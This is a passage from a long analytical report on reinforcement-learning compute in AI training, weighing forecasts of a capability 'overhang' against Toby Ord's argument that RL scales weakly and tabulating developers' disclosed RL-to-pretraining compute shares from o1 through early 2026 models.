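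RL could still be the cause if developers were using it on coding tasks before they trained models to reason at length. One commenter raised this possibility for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software work. The post tentatively attributes the acceleration to reasoning, partly because separate lines for reasoning models and other models also fit the data. Epoch AI's broader capabilities index shows a similar division, with the frontier rising 14 points a year since the first reasoning models and non-reasoning models rising 6. But if the acceleration began in early 2024, either something besides reasoning models started it or the shift is larger than Nesov thought.

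Nesov also expected a later slowdown in compute growth to use up the lead. Compute could stay on trend until companies finished their one-gigawatt data center sites in 2026, and models trained there would appear through 2027. The next step on the trend was a five-gigawatt site in 2028, but he expected one between 2029 and 2031. With the year gained from RL, models trained at such a site would reach the old trend's level for 2030 between 2030 and 2032.

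Greenblatt's work from later in 2025 casts doubt on the assumption that progress would return to its old slope when RL's boost ended. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he argued that a straight trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks from the inside as if it should break the trend, and that progress would have slowed without them. He considered improvements in RL environments already "priced in", contrary to people who expected them to cause a jump. He thought RL had probably caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025 but no massive break. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives the absence of unusually fast progress that year as a reason to expect full automation of AI research later.

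The same reasoning applies to the end of the RL boost. If the seven-month trend already depended on a series of new methods, the next one may arrive as RL's growth slows, and the trend may not clearly return to its old slope. Nesov's account holds only if RL was an unusually large addition to the normal series and nothing of similar size follows immediately.

### What the claim predicts for 2026

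At the start of 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the acceleration was a one-time effect that had ended by then, the doubling time should return to about seven months. The prediction for December differs clearly from a continuation of the faster trend:

| Doubling time during 2026 | Growth over the year | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
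|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the older trend) | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 131 days (METR's revised figure) | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 54 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a forecast made on this basis. Its author calculated that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, then raised the median to 24 because the trend might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours, so the forecast was consistent with either trend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was already about 12 hours.

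A long time horizon alone doesn't refute Nesov, because in his account the level stays permanently above the old trend. Testing his account requires measuring the doubling time after RL has caught up, and so requires a date for parity. According to a comment on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, only the newest models combined pretraining on the scale of 2024's largest clusters with RL on a similar scale. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were smaller than those clusters allowed. A small model's RL can match its own pretraining, which is parity in Nesov's sense, while still being far below the largest training runs, so convergence in Josh You's sense can come later. Fast progress in the first months of 2026 could still come from the catch-up, but the same pace late in the year would be hard to explain that way.

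Even a short doubling time in 2026 could reflect bigger base models rather than RL's growing share, with RL's one-time contribution already over. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov wrote in autumn 2026 that the preceding twelve months were probably the fastest year of growth in model size that language models would ever see. He roughly estimated that the largest practical models went from 2 trillion parameters in 2025 to 20 trillion in 2026, and that the next tenfold increase would take two years and the one after that four.

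Each new base model also reopens part of the gap. Nesov thinks OpenAI releases a new base with only a little RL at first and adds more in later versions. He thought that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 shared one base and that GPT-5.5 was the start of RL on a larger one. Comparing versions with the same base would test the claim more directly than looking at the overall trend. If extra RL compute was the main source of their gains, each version should improve less on the last as the RL stage approaches the size of the largest training runs.

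## The view that RL turns compute into ability too weakly

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that RL compute improves models surprisingly little, which would make any reserve of it less useful. Josh You and Greenblatt thought the reserve would soon run out. Ord's objection would apply even to a company that still had plenty, because on his figures each equal step in ability requires ten or a hundred times more RL than the last, and the steps are small.

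### Two slopes from one announcement

Ord compares RL compute with inference compute, which a finished model uses to reason before it answers. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's AIME scores, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and had no numbers, but a later version with relative labels confirms that each graph covers about a hundredfold range of compute.

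Over that range, more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, and more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or about 10,000 times more RL compute. Multiplying RL compute by k raises the score as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of k.

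Ord found the same slope in a graph from the launch of o3. On another version of AIME, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. o1 covered the first three orders of magnitude and o3 the last. He also found that, at equal scores, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, as his rule predicts for ten times more RL. If o3's tool use and better methods account for part of that saving, the extra compute alone saved less than Ord's rule implies.

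Percentages can distort such comparisons because a score can't exceed 100%. The odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) have no such limit. On the o1 graphs, 100 times more RL compute multiplied the odds by about 4, while 100 times more inference compute multiplied them by 16. Since 16 is 4 squared, RL still needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute to improve the odds by the same factor.

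Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord cites two earlier studies, one of them on board games, which found that matching the gain from 100 times more training takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

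The conversion from pretraining to inference is the weakest step in this argument, though a newer estimate gives a similar figure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute. At that rate, a GPT-sized step takes about 400,000 times more RL compute.

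### Why the first gains were almost free

Even with such poor returns, RL was a bargain at first because companies had spent so little on it. Suppose a company has spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on RL, and spends $1 billion a year running the model for customers. Increasing RL tenfold would cost an extra $18 million. By Ord's rule, getting the same improvement from longer reasoning would take about three times as many tokens, which would add $2 billion a year to the cost of running the model.

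At parity the company has already spent $200 million on RL, and the next tenfold increase costs $1.8 billion. That is still slightly less than the cost of a year of tripled token use, but the tenfold increase after that would cost $18 billion. So RL stops being nearly free at parity, though a company with enough customers might still find more of it worth buying. The company could no longer get a tenfold increase by moving compute from pretraining, because at parity that can only double RL.

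Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. xAI's Grok 4, which he took to have used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, trained on 200,000 GPUs. Scaling up a model like that a millionfold would mean replacing every GPU with five new data centers of 200,000 GPUs each, and the training run would use five years of the world's electricity.

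He thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached parity, and that 10 or 100 times more RL might still bring "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5. His forecast therefore allows for a final surge about as large as the one that believers in an overhang expected.

### What a reserve was worth

Ord's slopes make it possible to convert the earlier estimates of headroom into gains. The AIME column uses 15 points per tenfold increase.

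| Increase in RL | Gain on AIME | Equivalent increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times (Redwood Research, from o3) | 22 points | 5.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 100 times | 30 points | 10 times | 4.6 times |
| 170 times (Josh You, from R1) | 33 points | 13 times | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 times (Todd, from R1) | 45 points | 32 times | 10 times |

A hundredfold reserve is worth about a third of a GPT-sized step. Thirty points is a big gain for a model in the middle of the scale, but o3 already scored 88% and could gain at most 12. A hundredfold increase roughly quadruples the odds of a correct answer, which takes a model from 50% to about 80%, or from 88% to about 97%. Further gains would have to be measured on harder tests, and nobody outside the companies knows how quickly scores on those tests rise with RL compute.

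The same figures imply a best way to divide a training budget between pretraining and RL. On a logarithmic curve, the gain from an extra dollar is proportional to the slope divided by the amount already spent. Ord's slope for RL is a third of the slope for pretraining, so an extra dollar adds the same gain in either when RL spending is a third of pretraining spending. If the two kinds of training improve the same abilities and their gains add up, a developer that spends as much on RL as on pretraining is spending too much on RL.

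Pretraining and RL probably don't improve the same abilities. One reader of Ord's essay argued that RL teaches skills a model can't learn from text, and that these may matter more than a slightly better score on tasks that either method can improve. The supply of good text is also running out. For both reasons, a developer could sensibly give most of its compute to RL even if ability rises slowly with RL compute.

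### Problems that longer thinking can't solve

Other readers questioned whether inference compute can replace RL at all. The gains from longer thinking eventually level off, and RL may raise the performance at which they do. One reader asked whether xAI could take Grok 4 as it was before RL, let it think 100 times longer and match the results it got after RL. If it couldn't, 100 times more inference compute isn't a substitute for 10,000 times more RL.

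Ord agrees that RL lets a model make good use of longer reasoning, and he considers this RL's main benefit. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with its probable base, Sonnet 3.6. When both use the same number of tokens, the reasoning model is only slightly better. Most of its advantage comes from reasoning about 30 times longer. On Ord's rough figures, the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models but 30 times more to run at full ability. Unlike the one-time cost of RL training, the cost of longer reasoning recurs with every answer.

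Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). He writes that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's. But he agrees with Ord that RL does this largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. MIRI likewise reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and that the maximum number of tokens they can use productively has grown over time.

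Ord's exchange rate therefore holds only for problems that a model can already solve by thinking longer. The overhang argument was largely about long software tasks, many of which models couldn't solve however long they thought, so AIME scores probably understate how much ability a reserve could add. They don't overstate the running costs, because models use the most tokens on long tasks.

### Why RL might have a shallow slope

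Ord gave a reason to expect poor returns in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, every token the model predicts provides new information, at most 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In RL on tasks that a model either passes or fails, a whole attempt provides at most one bit. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. Agents may need a million tokens for one attempt, which makes the gap a hundred times wider.

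These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord cautions that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit.

The bigger difficulty is that a constant disadvantage doesn't make a curve less steep. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve on a logarithmic graph would move right and keep its slope. For the curve to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as it continues. A reader made this point in reply to Ord, who accepted that his explanation didn't quite fit the evidence.

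Longer attempts could account for part of the shallow slope. During DeepSeek's R1 training, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If ability depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the growth in attempt length alone halves the slope of ability against the logarithm of compute.

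The same reader suggested overfitting as another cause. While RL was cheap, developers could add compute faster than good problems, so the models learned more that was specific to the training problems and less that carried over to the test. That should improve once developers put as much effort into problems as into compute. He guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, compared with Ord's figure of 3 times. A GPT-sized step would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, and a hundredfold reserve would provide half to two thirds of that step.

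### Thin data, better methods and cheaper tokens

Denain doubts that the OpenAI graphs can support an estimate as precise as 10,000. They have few data points, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. He also complains that the axes have no numbers, but the relative labels resolve this. Still, nearly all the evidence on RL's slope comes from testing one company's models on one mathematics contest.

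Denain's more important argument is that better methods make the curve steeper. He cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which tested a training recipe called ScaleRL. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI's slope doubled, RL compute would be as effective as inference compute, and a hundredfold reserve would add 60 points on AIME instead of 30. Denain thinks OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the budget. He expects developers have since improved the slope, mainly through better and more varied tasks.

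He acknowledges that the ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI's results also give his argument little support so far, because the line from o1 to o3 didn't become noticeably steeper. It may have steepened after o3, but no comparable graph exists for later models.

Denain's third argument concerns running costs. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models catch up with larger ones, models reason more concisely and chips improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues,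 2025) also found rapid price declines at fixed scores on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks.

The decline may be slower for real work than on benchmarks. Denain notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Even a slower decline weakens Ord's claim that the costs of longer reasoning are a lasting burden. The decline doesn't change how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of RL compute, although cheaper tokens let the same chips generate more training attempts.

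### A controlled study of RL scaling

The OpenAI graphs are no substitute for the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems for testing. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the researchers recorded the share of correct attempts. They compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, tested the combined recipe in runs of 16,000 and then ran it once for 100,000.

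The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R(C) is the score at that point, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the score the run approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. When B is 1.7, as in the longest run, a 13-fold increase in compute takes the model from 10% of its total gain to 90%.

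Some choices raised the ceiling, most importantly a larger model, longer answers, more attempts in each training step and a different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Other choices mainly affected efficiency. For example, letting some chips generate new attempts while others trained on finished ones reduced idle time, so the model approached its ceiling sooner.

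Whether a component raises the ceiling or only improves efficiency can depend on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, nearly every version still reached about the same ceiling, and the versions differed mainly in how fast they reached it. The more precise arithmetic, which had helped a lot earlier, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place.

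The fitted values show how quickly each version uses up its potential. The last two columns apply the formula to two amounts of compute.

| Version | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain | Share of gain at 10,000 GPU-hours | Share at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 61% | 2,542 | 93% | 99.9% |
| Longer answers | 64.5% | 11,272 | 44% | 98% |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 46% | 98% |
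| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71% | 4,242 | 80% | 99.5% |

The curves also predicted results well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run closely forecast the next 50,000 and put the ceiling at 64.5%. A power law, the type of curve usually used in pretraining research, wrongly put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same data.

### Spending the reserve all at once

These results are bad news for a developer that hopes to simply make an existing RL run 100 times larger. With the larger batches, a run of 10,000 GPU-hours achieves 46% of the possible gain. Ten times more compute raises that to 98%. Another tenfold increase, which uses 90% of the reserve, adds only about 2% of the possible gain.

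A developer can avoid this by raising the ceiling as it adds compute. Longer answers and larger batches both raise it, but the model improves more slowly at first, so they help only in a large run. A bigger model works best. Scout beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. But a bigger model needs more pretraining, which uses machines that could otherwise run RL.

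The early recipes also couldn't have used a hundredfold increase in compute. A version of DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as too many attempts hit the length limit before finishing. Some methods that looked best in small runs fell behind in larger ones. A company that put its whole reserve into the first recipe that worked could have had the run fail. It needed to find a stable recipe first, and in this study the experiments to find one used about three times as much compute as the longest run.

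Once a developer has a stable recipe, a large run is less risky because the developer can predict the rest from the early part. In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit institute Ai2, describes the usual RL curve as "a quick rise then a slow saturation" and thinks the study's fits are most useful for deciding which algorithm to run longer. A developer can't use them to predict how much it would gain from harder problems or a different base model, the changes most likely to make a large reserve useful.

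The ceilings don't apply directly to frontier models. In this study, more compute meant more passes over the same problems, and most runs used only mathematics problems. The longest run also used far less compute than the roughly 14 million H100-hours that Greenblatt's guess implies for o3. OpenAI's graph kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, whereas the curve for the longest ScaleRL run makes most of its rise within a 13-fold increase. Either OpenAI's curve was much flatter or, more likely, the company kept changing the problems, the length of the answers and the algorithm as it scaled up.

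### Microsoft's long climb

Microsoft provided a detailed example of such a process in June 2026, when it released the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. The technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, includes curves from RL runs of thousands of steps, with improvement that the company calls "log-linear". The base model had not been trained on examples of written-out reasoning. After RL, the released model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming.

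Microsoft changed the training several times during the longest run, which covered mathematics, science and competitive programming. It raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens by repeated doubling. It also moved the run to newer base models as they became available. To carry over what the old model had learned, Microsoft trained the new one on about a million of the old model's successful attempts and then resumed RL. It used the same technique to restart the run after collapses, which became less frequent as its software improved.

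Microsoft also kept the problems at a useful difficulty. It assembled more than 5 million, and the model first made 16 attempts at each problem drawn in a round. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% of those attempts were correct, Microsoft dropped the problem from that round. Otherwise the model made a full set of 128 attempts. This avoids using most of the compute on groups of attempts that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

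The long climb in AIME scores supports the idea that RL can keep improving a model well beyond the point where a fixed recipe would level off, but it doesn't show how much improvement each unit of compute produced. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) plots the scores against training steps, and a late step with answers of up to 128,000 tokens uses far more compute than an early one with a limit of 8,000. Improvement that looks log-linear in steps is therefore slower when measured in compute. Some of the gain also came from the newer base models.

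Microsoft AI also found evidence that gains from RL on some tasks can carry over to others, which matters because Ord suspected that RL teaches narrower skills than pretraining. When it added mathematics, science and programming-contest problems to a separate run on software engineering, the run became more stable and the model got better at multi-step software tasks. Training on the software tasks neither helped nor harmed the model's performance on the other problems.

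## What developers disclosed about RL compute, from o1 to 2026

In early 2025, the developers that disclosed usable figures were spending about 5 to 10% as much chip time on RL as on pretraining. They could have done 10 to 20 times more RL within a model's own training budget. This estimate is based on a handful of disclosures, most of them made after early 2025. OpenAI, whose models started the discussion, disclosed only a ratio.

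### OpenAI's tenfold increase

OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025 with a livestream that included a graph of AIME scores against training compute. The last point for o3 is at ten times the compute of the last point for o1, released four months earlier. The claim that OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold in four months comes from this graph, although the presenters did not explain the compute axis.

Epoch AI concluded that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph had one ten-thousandth of the compute of the finished o3, yet it scored about 25%. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to stop pretraining at many very early stages and turn each partly trained model into a version of o1. The least trained of these would have done well on a contest that frontier models struggled with until late 2024.

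Other figures make that reading even less plausible. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o, the probable base model, at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. A ten-thousandth of that is at most 5e21 FLOP. DeepSeek's base model was trained with at least 600 times that much compute and scored only 15.6% on AIME 2024 before RL.

The graph also doesn't show whether OpenAI counted FLOP or GPU-time, or whether it included some training on written examples along with the RL. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1 and o3 share a base model, o3's RL compute as a share of pretraining compute was about ten times o1's. But the graph doesn't show whether that share rose from 1% to 10% or from 10% to 100%, which would leave very different amounts of room for further growth.

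### Two figures for DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders tried to fill this gap with DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 on many benchmarks. Ege Erdil made the first careful estimate of its RL compute for Epoch AI in January 2025, days after the model came out. He multiplied:

RL FLOP = steps × questions per step × attempts per question × tokens per attempt × active parameters × 8

The base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The usual factor of 6 becomes 8 because the model's attention mechanism roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text at these lengths. Erdil took 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens from graphs in DeepSeek's paper. The number of attempts per step wasn't in the first version of the paper, so he assumed 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per question, based on the company's earlier work. The result was about 2 trillion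 tokens and 6.1e23 FLOP, or 20% of the 3e24 FLOP used for pretraining. He called the assumed numbers of questions and attempts the biggest source of uncertainty.

Erdil's estimates of the number of attempts turned out to be far too high. He had assumed 65,536 per step, but the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 512. The whole run used 5.3 million attempts, roughly a hundredth of his 524 million.

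DeepSeek also disclosed that R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining had taken about 2.66 million GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues divide the first total by the second and report that RL used 3.75% of pretraining compute, measured in GPU time.

The difference between 20% and 3.75% therefore has two causes, the wrong number of attempts and the change of unit. With the correct number of attempts and an average of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Erdil's formula gives roughly 1e22 FLOP, or about 0.3% of pretraining. The chips could have performed about 5.5e23 FLOP in 101,000 hours at peak speed, so they ran at around 2% utilization, compared with 23% in pretraining. Erdil had assumed similar utilization in both stages and thought even 5% was unrealistically low for RL.

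He overestimated the number of attempts about a hundredfold, but he also greatly overestimated how much arithmetic a chip would do in an hour, so the two errors partly cancelled. His cost estimate of $1 million was only 3.4 times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for the whole project, including R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of training examples.

| Figure for DeepSeek's RL | RL share | Headroom |
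|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate, in FLOP | 20% | 6 times |
| R1-Zero and R1 together, in GPU-time | 5.3% | 20 times |
| R1-Zero alone, in GPU-time | 3.75% | 28 times |
| R1-Zero alone, in FLOP, with the correct number of attempts | about 0.3% | about 300 times |

The second row is the best guide to how much RL DeepSeek could have added, because chip time is the limit and R1 depended on both the R1-Zero run and its own. DeepSeek used cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero to start R1's training, which took another 41,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek could have reached the 300-fold figure only if RL could run as efficiently as pretraining.

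The correction also changes estimates that started from R1. Todd's increase from $1 million to $1 billion was a thousandfold, but starting from $294,000 it is 3,400-fold. Josh You had calculated that the largest training runs used 170 times as much compute as R1's RL. If R1-Zero's RL did as much arithmetic per chip-hour as pretraining, it used about 1.2e23 FLOP, and the gap is about 800 times. At the growth rates he assumed, RL would take three to four months longer to catch up.

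The correction also makes the estimates for o3 harder to reconcile. Ten times R1-Zero's chip time is about 1 million hours, whereas Greenblatt's guess for o3 implies about 14 million. Either OpenAI used far more chip time on o1 than DeepSeek used on R1-Zero, or his guess was much too high. OpenAI may well have used far more, since o1 was probably a larger model and OpenAI had much more hardware.

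### Models that learned from other models

Two other reasoning models from spring 2025 had even lower RL shares. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 1.5e23 FLOP at 30% utilization, or 0.4% of the 4e25 FLOP Meta used to pretrain the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with 90 steps of RL, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. If the average attempt had 10,000 tokens, the RL stage took about 4e19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute.

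The formula gives a headroom of about 270 for the first model and more than 10,000 for the second. Neither figure is a good guide to the frontier. Before RL, both models trained on written-out reasoning from other models, with Nvidia using examples from DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft using examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. They gained much of their ability by imitating models that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already trained with RL. Nvidia also couldn't have moved compute from pretraining to RL, because Meta had already done the pretraining.

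Nvidia used 140,000 GPU hours, almost the same as the 142,000 DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 together. Nemotron's RL share is about thirteen times lower than DeepSeek's because Llama's pretraining was about thirteen times larger. Since Nemotron's benchmark scores were also similar to R1's and o1's, neither its scores nor its RL share indicates how much RL a frontier model needed.

### Grok 4 reaches parity

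xAI made the first public claim of parity between RL and pretraining compute on 9 July 2025. *Grok 4* (2025) says the company used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much compute as before. A slide at the launch appeared to show that Grok 4 used equal compute for RL and pretraining, and as much pretraining compute as Grok 3. The Information reported a tenfold increase in RL over Grok 3.

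Together these claims imply that Grok 3 had an RL share of about 10% and a headroom of 11. xAI used nearly all of that headroom in one step within about five months. If pretraining stayed the same, total training compute grew only 1.8-fold while RL grew tenfold. This is the known case that best fits the overhang argument, although xAI had also doubled its cluster from about 100,000 GPUs.

The parity is probably in GPU-time. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilization ranges for pretraining and RL, equal GPU-time would mean half as many FLOP for RL. xAI's prices suggest a bigger difference. It charged five times as much for Grok 4's output tokens as for input tokens, and generating output uses chips much as RL does, while processing input is closer to pretraining. Grok 4's RL may have used only 20 to 50% as many FLOP as its pretraining.

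Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of those hours went to RL, the RL stage used about 123 million, which xAI's full cluster could supply in 26 days. The estimate relies on xAI's statements about how much it had scaled up, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, so it doesn't independently confirm that RL used as much compute as pretraining.

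According to R&D World, Elon Musk said at the launch of Grok 4 that it had "100 times more training than Grok 2", because compute had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. But the first increase was mainly in pretraining and the second was in RL, so the two can't be multiplied. If Grok 2 used 1 unit of compute, Grok 3 used about 10 for pretraining and 1 for RL, and Grok 4 used 10 for each, which makes the total increase about 20-fold. xAI also said it had made training six times more compute-efficient, but did not say whether the tenfold increase in RL already included that improvement.

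Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, added that Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival model. A tenth of 123 million hours is about 12 million, close to the 14 million that Greenblatt's guess implies for o3. This supports Greenblatt's guess only weakly, since Ba presumably had to guess his rivals' compute too.

### Uneven growth after Grok 4

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had expanded post-training on a relatively small model and used less total training compute than for GPT-4.5. It assumed that GPT-5's RL compute was 10 to 200% of its pretraining compute, which corresponds to a headroom of 11 at the low end and 1.5 at the high end. If the base was still GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis believes, the RL stage could have used between 1e24 and 1e26 FLOP.

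Other large developers had moved much less compute to reinforcement learning. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that Google had used less than 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google increased the amount for Gemini 3, but SemiAnalysis still considered it small compared with other laboratories' post-training compute. It put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5%. On that estimate, more than a year after o1, Alibaba could still increase post-training compute about 20-fold before it matched pretraining. Google was competing at the frontier with most of its reserve unused, helped by large gains from pretraining.

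DeepSeek's growth was slow too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, reports a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". That budget covers all post-training, including the RL training of separate specialist models for six areas such as mathematics and coding. DeepSeek then trained the final model on the specialists' output and put it through more RL.

If the 10% refers to V3's original pretraining, it comes to at least 266,000 H800-hours, about 1.8 times what DeepSeek used for R1. Even a 20% share would be less than a fourfold increase in almost a year. At the pace set from o1 to o3, RL compute would have grown several hundredfold in that time. DeepSeek's researchers listed too little post-training compute among the main weaknesses of open models.

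Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it, made the clearest disclosure. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from early 2026, states that the company scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1. Post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model.

If nearly all of this post-training was RL, Composer 1 had an RL share of at least 5% and a headroom of at most 21 times. Cursor then increased RL compute 20 times. It didn't have to give up any pretraining of its own to do this, because the base model already existed. In Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 1.5 scores 6 to 9 points higher than Composer 1 on three coding benchmarks, although it also had new features, such as the ability to summarize its own work when it ran out of space.

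### The size of the gap

The table applies the headroom formula to all these models. For o1 and o3, the lower estimates assume that o1 used as much chip time as R1-Zero, and the higher ones assume that Greenblatt was right about o3. Both sets of estimates compare RL with GPT-4o's pretraining, which would have taken 7 to 35 million H100-hours at 40% utilization.

| Date | Model | RL compute | RL share | Unit of the share | Basis | Headroom |
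|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 0.1 to 1.4 million H100-hours | 0.3 to 20% | GPU-time | Estimated | 6 to 350 times |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 142,000 H800-hours | 5.3% | GPU-time | Disclosed | 20 times |
| Early 2025 | Grok 3 | A tenth of Grok 4's | About 10% | Probably GPU-time | Inferred from company claims | 11 times |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | Under 5% | Compute, all post-training | Estimated | Over 21 times |
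| Apr 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | 0.4% | FLOP | Hours disclosed, share estimated | About 270 times |
| Apr 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | 4e19 FLOP | Under 0.01% | FLOP | Estimated | Over 10,000 times |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 10 times o1's | 3 to 200% | GPU-time | Ratio disclosed, share estimated | 1.5 to 35 times |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 123 million H100-hours | About 100% | Probably GPU-time | Share claimed by xAI, hours estimated | 2 times |
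| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP | 10 to 200% | FLOP | Estimated | 1.5 to 11 times |
| Late 2025 | Composer 1 | A twentieth of Composer 1.5's | At least 5% | Compute, unit not given | Inferred from disclosure | At most 21 times |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 266,000 H800-hours | Over 10% | Cost, all post-training | Share disclosed, hours inferred | Under 11 times |
| Jan 2026 | Qwen | Unknown | About 5% | Compute, all post-training | Estimated | 21 times |
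| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | 20 times Composer 1's | Over 100% | Compute, all post-training | Disclosed | Under 2 times |

Where the share covers all post-training, RL's own share is smaller and its headroom somewhat larger.

Most of the early figures suggest a headroom of tenfold to about twentyfold, leaving out the two models that learned from other models. A hundredfold headroom requires a share of 1%, which matches Epoch AI's statement that most models until recently had 100 times more pretraining than post-training. That statement fits models from before o1 better than the first large reasoning models. DeepSeek and xAI had already used a good part of the reserve by the time outsiders began to discuss it in 2025.

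The main uncertainty is OpenAI's RL share for o1. The joint essay estimates it at less than 10%, which would put o1's headroom at a factor of more than 11. If the share was 1%, OpenAI could still have increased RL compute about tenfold after o3. If it was close to 10%, o3 was already near parity with pretraining, and RL compute could have grown much further only with a larger training budget.

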